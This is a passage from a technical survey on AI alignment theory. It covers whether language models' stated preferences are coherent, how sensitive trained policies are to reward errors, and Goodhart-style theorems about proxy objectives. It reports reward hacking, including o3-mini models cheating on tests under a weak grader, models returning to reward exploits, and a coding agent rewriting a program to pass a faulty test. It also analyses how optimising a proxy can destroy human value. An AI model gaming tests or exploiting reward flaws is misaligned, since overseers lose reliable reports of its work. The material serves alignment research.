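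Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the presentation of the questions mattered by translating them into other languages, adding typing errors, changing the option labels and placing them after long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across these changes. Even when the correlation over many outcomes is high, outcomes with similar utilities can switch order. Changing the role a model plays may matter more. Andrews cites a study in which assigning models expert personas, such as "economist", made their spending choices substantially less consistent.

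When they had no clear preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of which outcome each letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, since averaging the answers over both orders gives a 50–50 split and makes the utilities fit better. But a model that had incomplete preferences, or one that ignored the options, could answer the same way.

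The forced choice makes these explanations hard to tell apart. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no ranking. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead defines completeness as always answering with one of the options offered. A softmax policy can't fully satisfy this definition, because it gives every token a nonzero probability.

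Making an option slightly better gives a stronger test than repeating the question. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They checked the order of the versions with another model and kept 100 sets. They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

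On average, only 59.5% of these seven-point curves kept the right order. The models were able to order the versions, since they picked the better of two 97.3% of the time when given both together.

| Model | Curves in the right order, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
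| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering helped five of these six models, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Coherence didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, which is unexpected given the earlier results.

The test is strict because a single dip on a curve counts as a failure. If the six steps on each curve were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to about 92% of steps being in the right order. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. A utility function summarises most of these models' choices well, but it isn't reliable enough to support conclusions about small changes in an outcome, which continuity and slopes depend on.

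Models can also be inconsistent in their numerical answers. Ford and colleagues gave six models a description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. They asked for the most the user would pay for one item, and separately for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two. If a model answers $300 for flight X and $240 for flight Y, and both cost $200, then Y should have to become $60 cheaper. No single set of dollar values reproduced the average answers to both kinds of question, and the discrepancies were large. This result concerns the models' predictions of someone else's preferences, and it depends on the assumption that each extra dollar matters equally. Even so, a utility function fitted to one kind of question may predict answers to the other poorly.

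### Whether the measured preferences guide behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

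| Comparison | How often blind judges preferred the text from the first prompt |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for effort, or no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the outcome's utility had no detectable effect. The other rows rule out the explanations that the models couldn't write better, that the judges couldn't recognize better writing, or that the models ignored stated consequences altogether.

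A utility function that predicts 94% of a model's answers to a questionnaire can fail to predict what the model does in another setting, so an evaluator has to test the function in the kind of setting where the conclusion will be used. The experiment doesn't show that the models have no goals, since they might give much more weight to following instructions than to what a fictional sponsor does with its money.

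### Testing continuity

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test continuity and the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They tell a model to maximise money, then look for a single point at which it switches between a sure outcome and a lottery. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often overall. But a model that can calculate expected values will pass this continuity test, and small sums of money can clearly be traded off against one another, so the result doesn't show whether the model treats some outcome as infinitely bad.

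Other consistency tests can't detect a failure of continuity. Andrews observes that continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are only finitely many options. The economist Sydney Afriat proved a precise version of this for spending choices. If a finite set of such choices fits any utility function under which every bundle of goods has a better one nearby, it also fits a continuous utility function.

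For example, suppose an agent can buy units of speed and readability and gives speed strict priority, so it spends its whole budget on speed whatever the prices. The smooth utility "speed plus $w$ times readability" leads to the same purchases if $w$ is smaller than every ratio of readability's price to speed's price in the data. A smooth utility function therefore fits everything the agent bought, even though no numerical utility function represents its actual preferences.

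Gambles that risk disaster are more informative. If a model turns down a gain worth 1 because of a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, its penalty for disaster must be at least about a billion. No finite number of refusals can show that the penalty is infinite, but a single deliberate acceptance would show that the model does not give strict priority to avoiding that disaster. An evaluator should therefore offer a model very small risks of the outcomes it is supposed never to accept, and repeat the offers to rule out random mistakes and misread probabilities.

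### What a smooth training objective leaves open

Knowing how engineers trained the system can't replace these tests, because the training objective $J$ depends only on what the policy does in training situations. Two policies that give every action the same probability in all of those situations have exactly the same $J$, even if they behave very differently elsewhere.

Suppose every test in the coding agent's training data is correct. The goals "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" then lead to the same patches. After deployment, the agent encounters a test with the wrong tax rate. An agent that aims to pass the tests changes the program to charge that rate, while one that aims to make the program work reports the faulty test. More training on the old data wouldn't distinguish the two goals, because both earn the same reward there. The agent could also have learned neither goal,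 only a set of habits that work on familiar bugs.

If just 20 yes-or-no decisions never come up in training, over a million combinations of behaviour have the same $J$. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's design, its initial parameters and the course of training. The smoothness of $J$ doesn't make the agent more likely to learn behaviour that fits a smooth utility.

Training on a smooth objective can even produce a sharp threshold. Suppose a network decides whether a web service meets the 100 ms limit, and its chance of accepting a response time follows the logistic curve given earlier, with a steepness $w$ that training can change. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. If half the training examples are 99 ms and half are 101 ms, the expected reward is $J(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. This function is smooth and always increases with $w$, so gradient ascent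 keeps making the curve steeper.

| $w$ | $J$ | Chance of accepting 99.9 ms | Chance of accepting 100.1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | almost 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The network is infinitely differentiable for every finite $w$, but its behaviour approaches a step at 100 ms as $w$ grows. If the deployed program always takes the more probable action, the step is exact for any positive $w$.

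An evaluator could also make the opposite mistake at $w = 1$, where the chance of acceptance changes gradually with the response time, by inferring a mild preference for faster services. The reward contains no such preference, and the gradual change comes entirely from the randomness of a half-trained policy.

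## Checking how far behaviour moves when the objective changes slightly

The objective an agent learns from is rarely exactly what its designers meant, because reward models contain errors and engineers keep revising them. Even when the objective is smooth, a slight change in it can completely change which action is best, though the highest achievable score changes only slightly.

### Berge's maximum theorem

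Suppose an agent chooses among options, and the score of each option also depends on a setting, such as the size of an error in the reward. The options form a finite list or a closed, bounded range, and the score varies continuously with both the option and the setting. The mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959 that two things follow:

- The best achievable score varies continuously with the setting.
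- If the setting approaches some value and the best options approach a limit, that limit is one of the best options at that value.

The second result still allows an option to stop being best. When two options tie for best, the slightest change in the setting can make one better than the other.

Suppose action A is worth 1.00 and action B is worth 0.99. If an error lowers A's score to 0.98, the best choice switches from A to B, but the best score falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. The best score can never change by more than the largest error in any action's score.

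The same thing can happen with continuous actions and a very smooth score. Suppose a self-driving car has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other. Its sideways position is $x$, between $-2$ and $2$, and its score is

$$-(x^2-1)^2 + e\,x,$$

where $e$ is a slight preference for the right. This function has derivatives of every order in both $x$ and $e$. Yet the best position is about $1.001$ when $e = 0.01$ and about $-1.001$ when $e = -0.01$, so the car changes sides as $e$ passes through zero. If the score had a single peak, as $-x^2 + e\,x$ does, the best position would be $e/2$ and would move gradually.

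To check whether a choice is stable, we therefore need to know how far the best option's score is ahead of the next best. If this lead is $\Delta$ and every score is wrong by less than $\Delta/2$, the best option stays the best. In the first example, $\Delta$ is 0.01, so only errors below 0.005 are certain to be harmless. Errors large enough to reverse a choice are realistic, since *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how to flip a reward model's preference with minimal rewordings that keep the meaning.

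### Softmax choice

Suppose the agent instead chooses by softmax, with each score divided by a temperature $T$. At $T = 0.1$ it picks A 52.5% of the time, and the error of 0.02 reduces this to 47.5%. The probability changes by at most $1/(4T)$ per unit of change in the gap between the scores, so a change of 0.02 in the gap can move it by at most 5 percentage points.

The table shows the effect of other temperatures. The last column gives the chance that the agent picks one of 1,000 added poor options, each worth 0.5.

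| Temperature | Chance of A | Chance of A with the error | Chance of a poor option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

At a temperature of 0.001 the choice is still continuous, but an error of 0.02 reverses it almost completely. At 0.1 the choice is stable, but the agent mostly picks poor options because there are so many of them. This problem would be severe for a language model, because it has an enormous number of possible outputs and most of them are nonsense.

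With only A and B available, little value is lost. At $T = 0.1$, the agent's average true value is 0.9952 without the error and 0.9948 with it, while an agent that always takes the higher score gets 1.00 and 0.99. The stability also depends on sampling, because a deployed program that always takes the most probable action still switches from A to B with the error.

### A penalty for leaving a reference model

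Engineers can avoid the problem with poor options by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

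The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much divergence costs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy as follows:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:
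$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0.$$
3. Solve for $\pi(y)$. It equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a constant that is the same for every output.
4. Choose the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1:
$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

This is the only maximum, because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this formula by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness plus a bonus for outputs that are likely under the reference model. If the reference model gives every output the same probability,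 the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax with temperature $\beta$.

The penalty keeps outputs with equal rewards in the same proportions as in the reference model. If two patches pass the tests and the reference model writes the readable one three times as often, the best policy does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. A slight error $\varepsilon$ in one patch's reward multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, which is close to 1 if $\beta$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$.

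We can also bound the change for any kind of output, such as patches that delete a test. If no reward is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the odds of such an output change by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, so its probability changes by at most $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$.

A larger $\beta$ makes the policy more stable but keeps it closer to what the reference model could already do. For example, if the reward is 1 for fixing a bug and 0 otherwise, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy's rate of fixing bugs closer to the reference model's.

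| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Success if the reference model succeeds 1% of the time | Success if it succeeds once in 10,000 | Factor by which an error of 0.02 changes the odds of two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.5% | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 69% | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 99.998% | 1.49 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 485 million |

By this calculation, a penalty weight between 0.05 and 0.1 reduces capability only slightly and still limits the effect of small errors. Experiments are less encouraging. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising the weight to 0.04 in GRPO delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), a model scored 26.6 on a programming benchmark with no penalty, 29.4 with a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 with 0.005. That penalty applied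 only to tokens the model was already fairly certain about.

These weights aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, partly because GRPO rescales rewards. The formula describes only the best policy, and *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* found that a large penalty slows learning. The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately, but changing a network's parameters affects many outputs at once. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple policies, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one. With eight different base models, the policies learned to produce valid outputs almost every time but lost nearly all their variety. Other policies of the same kind stayed much closer to the target distribution.

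### Xu's analysis of language models

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies Berge's theorem to reinforcement learning for language models. The situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $\gamma$ be the discount. Suppose no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Xu proves that:

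- No value of $Q^*$ changes by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
- The optimal policy changes continuously if every situation has a single best action, both under the current reward and under all rewards close to it.
- If a finite number of actions tie for best in some situation, the optimal policy can jump. For a policy that picks evenly among $m$ tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can move $(m-1)/m$ of the probability.
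- With a bonus for randomness of weight $\alpha$, the policy is a softmax, and the probability that moves in any situation is at most $\varepsilon/\big(2\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)$.

To prove the jump, Xu adds a small amount $\delta$ to $Q^*$ for one of the tied actions, then solves for the reward that would produce these new values. That reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\,\delta$, but it makes that action the only optimal one.

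The continuity result offers less protection than it seems to. Actions A and B, worth 1.00 and 0.99, satisfy its condition because A is the only best action, but an error of 0.02 is enough to reverse the choice. Because tokens are discrete, continuity only means that small enough errors leave the best token unchanged. Xu's first result guarantees this when the best token's lead in $Q^*$ is more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a lead of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.00005. The softmax bound also weakens over long horizons. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same discount, it is $500\,\varepsilon$, which is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.002.

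Tied actions earn the same reward, so a jump between them matters only if they differ in something the reward leaves out. Pass-or-fail rewards create many ties, because every patch that passes the tests gets a 1. Xu uses this to explain several findings by other researchers. For instance, when OpenAI trained o3-mini models with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%, whereas a model trained with a stronger grader didn't cheat.

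This is good evidence that models exploit incomplete rewards, but the theorem is about arbitrarily small changes to the reward, and replacing the grader is a large one. Another of Xu's cases is a length penalty of 0.0003 per token, presented as a way to break ties among correct answers. An answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct.

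Xu also ran a more direct experiment, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images using separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Two runs differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models scored quite differently on several safety and values benchmarks. A third run used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its results also differed considerably from the first run's.

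These results don't establish a jump. Xu doesn't report the size of the modification, and a comparison of two reward models can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous response. Xu also trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference could be random variation between runs, although a second training framework gave comparable results, which suggests that this variation was limited. The penalty for moving away from the reference model had a weight of only 0.001. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

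No later study appears to have tested the theorem directly. The closest is *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which trained two small language models that first exploited a flaw in the reward, then solved problems legitimately, and in some settings later returned to the exploit. The experimenters capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the models returned to the exploit, so the timing of the change in strategy shifted step by step even though the change itself was drastic.

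### What a finite training run does

Xu's theorem compares optimal policies, but a training run stops after a finite number of steps. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) models reinforcement learning as a fixed number of gradient steps from a base model. If the policy is smooth and the gradients are exact, the parameters after each step are a smooth function of the previous parameters and the rewards. The final parameters are therefore a smooth function of the base model's parameters and the rewards, so they cannot jump when the rewards change slightly.

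Suppose an agent picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains with a step size of 1. The slope of its objective is $0.01\,p(1-p)$ with the correct rewards and $-0.01\,p(1-p)$ with the incorrect ones.

| Steps | Chance of A, correct rewards | Chance of A with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

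The error has barely changed the agent's behaviour after 100 steps, but has reversed it after 10,000. As training continues, this change approaches the jump in the optimum. Stopping early therefore limits sensitivity to errors, much as a penalty does, but also limits what the agent learns. For the bug that the reference model fixes once in 10,000 attempts, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ succeeds 69% of the time, but a training run may stop long before reaching that policy because it starts where the objective is so flat.

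Gradual changes in a model's parameters can produce changes in behaviour that look sudden. Suppose training raises the logit of some bad behaviour by 0.1 per step. The behaviour takes about 92 steps to go from one case in a million to 1%, a rise an evaluator could easily miss, and another 92 to go from 1% to 99%. *SimHack* (2026) similarly adds gradually changing offsets to a model's initial logits to predict when reward hacking will become detectable. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), an artificial reward for using the word "absolutely" led models to use it nearly as often as possible within 100 training steps.

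GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation brings the jump back. If half the attempts in a group earn 1.00 and half earn 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the weights are $+1$ and $-1$, as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. In large groups containing only these two actions, the slope becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ whenever A earns more, however small the difference, and changes sign when B earns more. After ten steps the agent picks A about 97% of the time with the correct rewards and 3% with the error. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the response is technically continuous, but it is gradual only when the difference in reward is about as small as that constant. Xu's experiment also normalised rewards within groups, which may have amplified the slight modification to the safety reward model.

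One remedy is to remove small differences from the reward before training. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models are oversensitive, and that grouping their scores into clusters led to better policies. Grouping deliberately creates ties, which Xu's theorem treats as the source of instability. But when two outputs earn the same reward, training does not directly favour either, so their relative frequency depends mostly on the starting model. The experiments used only one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO. A small error can also still move a score across a nearby boundary between clusters.

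Small steps also don't protect a training run from every disturbance. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) briefly raised the learning rate once while training a simulated running robot. PPO's performance collapsed and never recovered, while two other algorithms that had performed comparably stayed stable.

Engineers can measure how sensitive their training is by changing the reward by several amounts and training several runs at each. In the example without normalisation, an error that turns A's lead of 0.01 into a deficit of 0.01 moves its probability by 73 percentage points after 1,000 steps. An error a tenth as large, which turns a lead of 0.001 into a deficit of 0.001, moves it by 12 points. With normalisation, the shift would be nearly the same for both errors.

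## Checking which alignment results need a smooth objective

Many warnings about misaligned AI rest on theorems about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In these theorems, an agent optimises a proxy that differs from what people value, and strong optimisation wastes or destroys that value. Most of the theorems still apply when the agent's objective has jumps or kinks. None of the results below needs derivatives, and several don't need continuity. The jumps in the best action described earlier can also happen when the objective is smooth.

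### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people care about. The robot's proxy includes only some of them. People's utility and the proxy are both continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute they include. Trade-offs arise from a resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

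Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and no attribute can go below 0.

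| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement were too low, and then falls below its starting level. The omitted attributes end at their minimum because as long as one is above its minimum, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

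The loss in this example is small, but by the main theorem, losses can be as large as we like if, for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, utility ends at or below $u$ provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

A case with two attributes shows what compactness does. Let utility be $x + y$ and the proxy be $x$ alone.

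| Constraint | Lowest possible $y$ | Final $x$ | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y \le 0$ | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| $x + y \le 0$ | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| $e^x + e^y \le 2$ | −10 | 0.69 | −9.3 |
| $e^x + e^y \le 2$ | −100 | 0.69 | −99.3 |

Under the first constraint, $x$ can rise without limit and make up for any loss of $y$. The states with utility of at least $-1$ form an unbounded strip, so they aren't compact, and the robot does no harm. Under the second constraint, $x$ can't exceed 0.69, so keeping utility at $-1$ or above requires $y$ to stay above $-1.7$. The robot still lowers $y$ further, even though it gains almost nothing by doing so.

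The recommender doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them. An attribute of $-3$ uses as much of the resource as one of $3$, so the constraint isn't strictly increasing below zero. The robot would stop at zero even if lower values were possible, and utility would never fall below 14.14.

The proof of the main theorem has three steps:

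1. On a compact set, a continuous proxy has a highest value. Take the state where the proxy is highest among those with utility of at least $u$.
2. Lower an omitted attribute slightly. Because the constraint is continuous and strictly increasing, this leaves room to raise a mentioned one.
3. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least $u$. The proxy's optimum must therefore have utility below $u$.

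The proof never uses a slope. People's utility can even have jumps, as long as the compactness condition holds. But the guarantee can fail if attributes change in steps. If $x$ has to be a whole number in the second constraint, it can never exceed 0, so the robot gains nothing by cutting $y$ below 0. The guarantee also depends on the proxy being strictly increasing. If the proxy stops rising at $x = 0.5$, whether smoothly or with a kink, the robot has no reason to push $y$ below about $-1.05$.

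### A proxy with one wrong peak

A proxy can also be correct almost everywhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who test whether an agent's value function $g$ is close to the human value function $f$, then let the agent optimise the world for $g$. One kind of agent with optimising power $k$ reaches state $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}$, where $p$ is the starting distribution. This is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $1/k$. Cross and colleagues call $g$ catastrophic if the expected human value falls to its minimum as $k$ grows, whatever the starting distribution and however the agent concentrates probability on high values of $g$.

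With finitely many states, a single error can make a proxy catastrophic. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 is catastrophic. In general, if people give no state the top value of 1, ruling out catastrophic proxies requires allowing no errors. With 20 switches, that means being right about all of the roughly one million settings. If people do value some states at 1, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every one of them and at least one other state.

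For continuous values, the states are points in the cube $[0,1]^n$, and both functions are continuous and reach 0 and 1. The test requires $f$ and $g$ to differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ with probability less than $\beta$, when states come from some probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy passes this test for every $f$ and however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. They construct it as follows:

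1. Trim the extremes of $f$, so that its highest values drop slightly below 1 and its lowest rise slightly above 0. This changes no value by more than the tolerance.
2. At a state $b$ where $f(b) = 0$, add a thin cone that rises to 1. This is now the only peak of $g$.
3. Add a similar cone down to 0 elsewhere, because the model requires $g$ to reach 0.
4. Make the cones thin enough that a random test state falls inside one with probability less than $\beta$.

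For example, let human value be $f(x) = x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1\%$. We trim the values to between 0.05 and 0.95 and put a spike of width 0.004 at $x = 0$ and a dip of the same width at $x = 1$. The functions then differ by more than 0.1 on at most 0.8% of states. Starting from a uniform distribution, optimisation has these effects:

| Optimising power $k$ | Equivalent KL penalty weight | Chance of ending in the spike | Average human value |
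|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no optimisation | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.87 |
| 150 | 0.0067 | 49% | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Moderate optimisation is good for people here, and harm occurs only when the agent can exploit the small difference between 0.95 and 1. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of states lands in the spike about 0.4% of the time and achieves an average human value of 0.94, but one that picks from the top 0.01% always lands in the spike.

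Continuity makes the theorem harder to prove because the proxy must rise gradually to its false peak. If jumps were allowed, $g$ could equal $1 - f$ in a small region around $b$. Testing the proxy only at the worst state doesn't help much. No proxy that passes this test can bring human value to its minimum, but some can bring it as close as we like.

### What a Lipschitz bound adds

The spike in the example has a slope of about 240, and thinner spikes are steeper, so a limit on slopes should rule some of them out. Cross and colleagues don't calculate how much such a limit would help, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose both functions are Lipschitz with constant 10, the tolerance is 0.1, test states are uniform on the cube, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any coordinate.

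1. A catastrophic $g$ reaches 1 at some state $b$. An agent could put all its probability on $b$, so $f(b)$ must be 0.
2. The gap between the functions at $b$ is therefore 1. Each function changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, so the gap shrinks by at most 20 per unit.
3. The gap stays above 0.1 at every state closer to $b$ than $0.9/20 = 0.045$.
4. If $b$ is in a corner of the cube, these states fill a smaller cube with sides of 0.045. Anywhere else they take up more room.

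So the functions must disagree on at least $0.045^n$ of the space, or $\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2K}\right)^n$ for a general Lipschitz constant $K$.

| Dimensions | Smallest possible share of disagreement | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 65 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 5 | 2 in 10 million | 16 million |
| 10 | 3 in $10^{14}$ | 88 trillion |

In one dimension, a test that allows less than 4.5% disagreement excludes every catastrophic proxy, but in ten dimensions no practical amount of random testing could show that the disagreement is below the bound. A smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't help much, because a function that goes from 0 to 1 on this cube needs a constant of at least 1, which still gives a bound of only 0.03% in ten dimensions. A description of the real world would have far more than ten dimensions.

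The bound also assumes the tests cover the space evenly. If few test states come from near $b$, the functions can disagree there without affecting the measured error rate. Evaluators would do better to search for the states the proxy scores highest and ask people about those, if people can judge them.

### Proxies with the wrong trade-offs

A limit on slopes does not protect against a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but trades them off differently than people do. Cross and colleagues credit Neth (2026) with suggesting proxies of this kind, in a review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result.

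Suppose human value is $2a + b$, the proxy is $a + 2b$, and resources limit $a + b$ to 1, with neither attribute below 0. People would choose $a = 1$, for a value of 2. The agent chooses $b = 1$, which people value at 1. Both functions are infinitely differentiable, and neither changes by more than three times the largest change in an attribute.

Cross and colleagues prove that how low human value can fall under such a proxy depends on the Pareto frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible attribute values are bounded, some continuous, strictly increasing proxy drives human value down to $\eta$ or below exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of $\eta$ or below. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely, because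 serving the most meals possible is a point on the frontier.

The proxy's construction starts with a surface of equally good points that touches the feasible region only at the bad frontier point. A state's proxy value is how far every attribute would have to fall, by the same amount, to reach that surface. Raising every attribute by $t$ therefore raises the proxy by exactly $t$. Since the proxy is also strictly increasing, it can't change by more than the largest change in any attribute, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

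Sharing all the attributes limits the damage. The agent always moves to the frontier, and in the example with $a$ and $b$ it never ends at $a = b = 0$, which people value at 0. A complete catastrophe requires a feasible point that is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes at once. Cross and colleagues call such regions possible but "not terribly natural".

### Whether training favours harmless proxies

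Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the proxy with the spike as unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They also cite work by Dingle and others (2020) as evidence that machine-learning models tend towards simple functions. An optimist could therefore reply that training should rarely find a smooth function with a narrow spike at the worst possible state, because it is more complicated than the same function without the spike.

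They answer that a general bias toward simple functions isn't enough to calculate the probability of a catastrophic proxy. Theorists usually measure a function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, which depends on the programming language. The spiked function would be simple in a language that had a one-letter command for it. To calculate the probability, someone would have to find out which language matches the bias of actual training. This is a good objection to a claimed proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that real networks contain such spikes.

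Some evidence suggests that trained networks give high scores to the wrong inputs. Minimal rewordings can flip a reward model's preference, as described earlier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cites, as an example of reward hacking, a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on image classifiers that make high-confidence predictions for unrecognisable images. Both findings weaken the assumption that a network that is accurate on ordinary inputs behaves simply on other inputs, though neither involves a peak at the worst state.

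The optimistic reply also doesn't cover the other kinds of proxy. The function $a + 2b$ is as simple as $2a + b$, and a function that leaves out $b$ is simpler than either. If training favours simple functions, it may make spikes less likely but missing attributes more likely.

### How much designers have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is about how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe. In its model, outcomes and policies form countable sets, with no notion of distance between the elements. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent that knows its environment chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

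The model has two baselines. An agent that acts without knowing anything is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that skilfully optimises a random reward achieves an average true reward near 0, because almost all outcomes are worthless. The paper counts an average below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two baselines as catastrophic. If the proxy avoids catastrophe, the information it contains about the true reward, in bits, is at least

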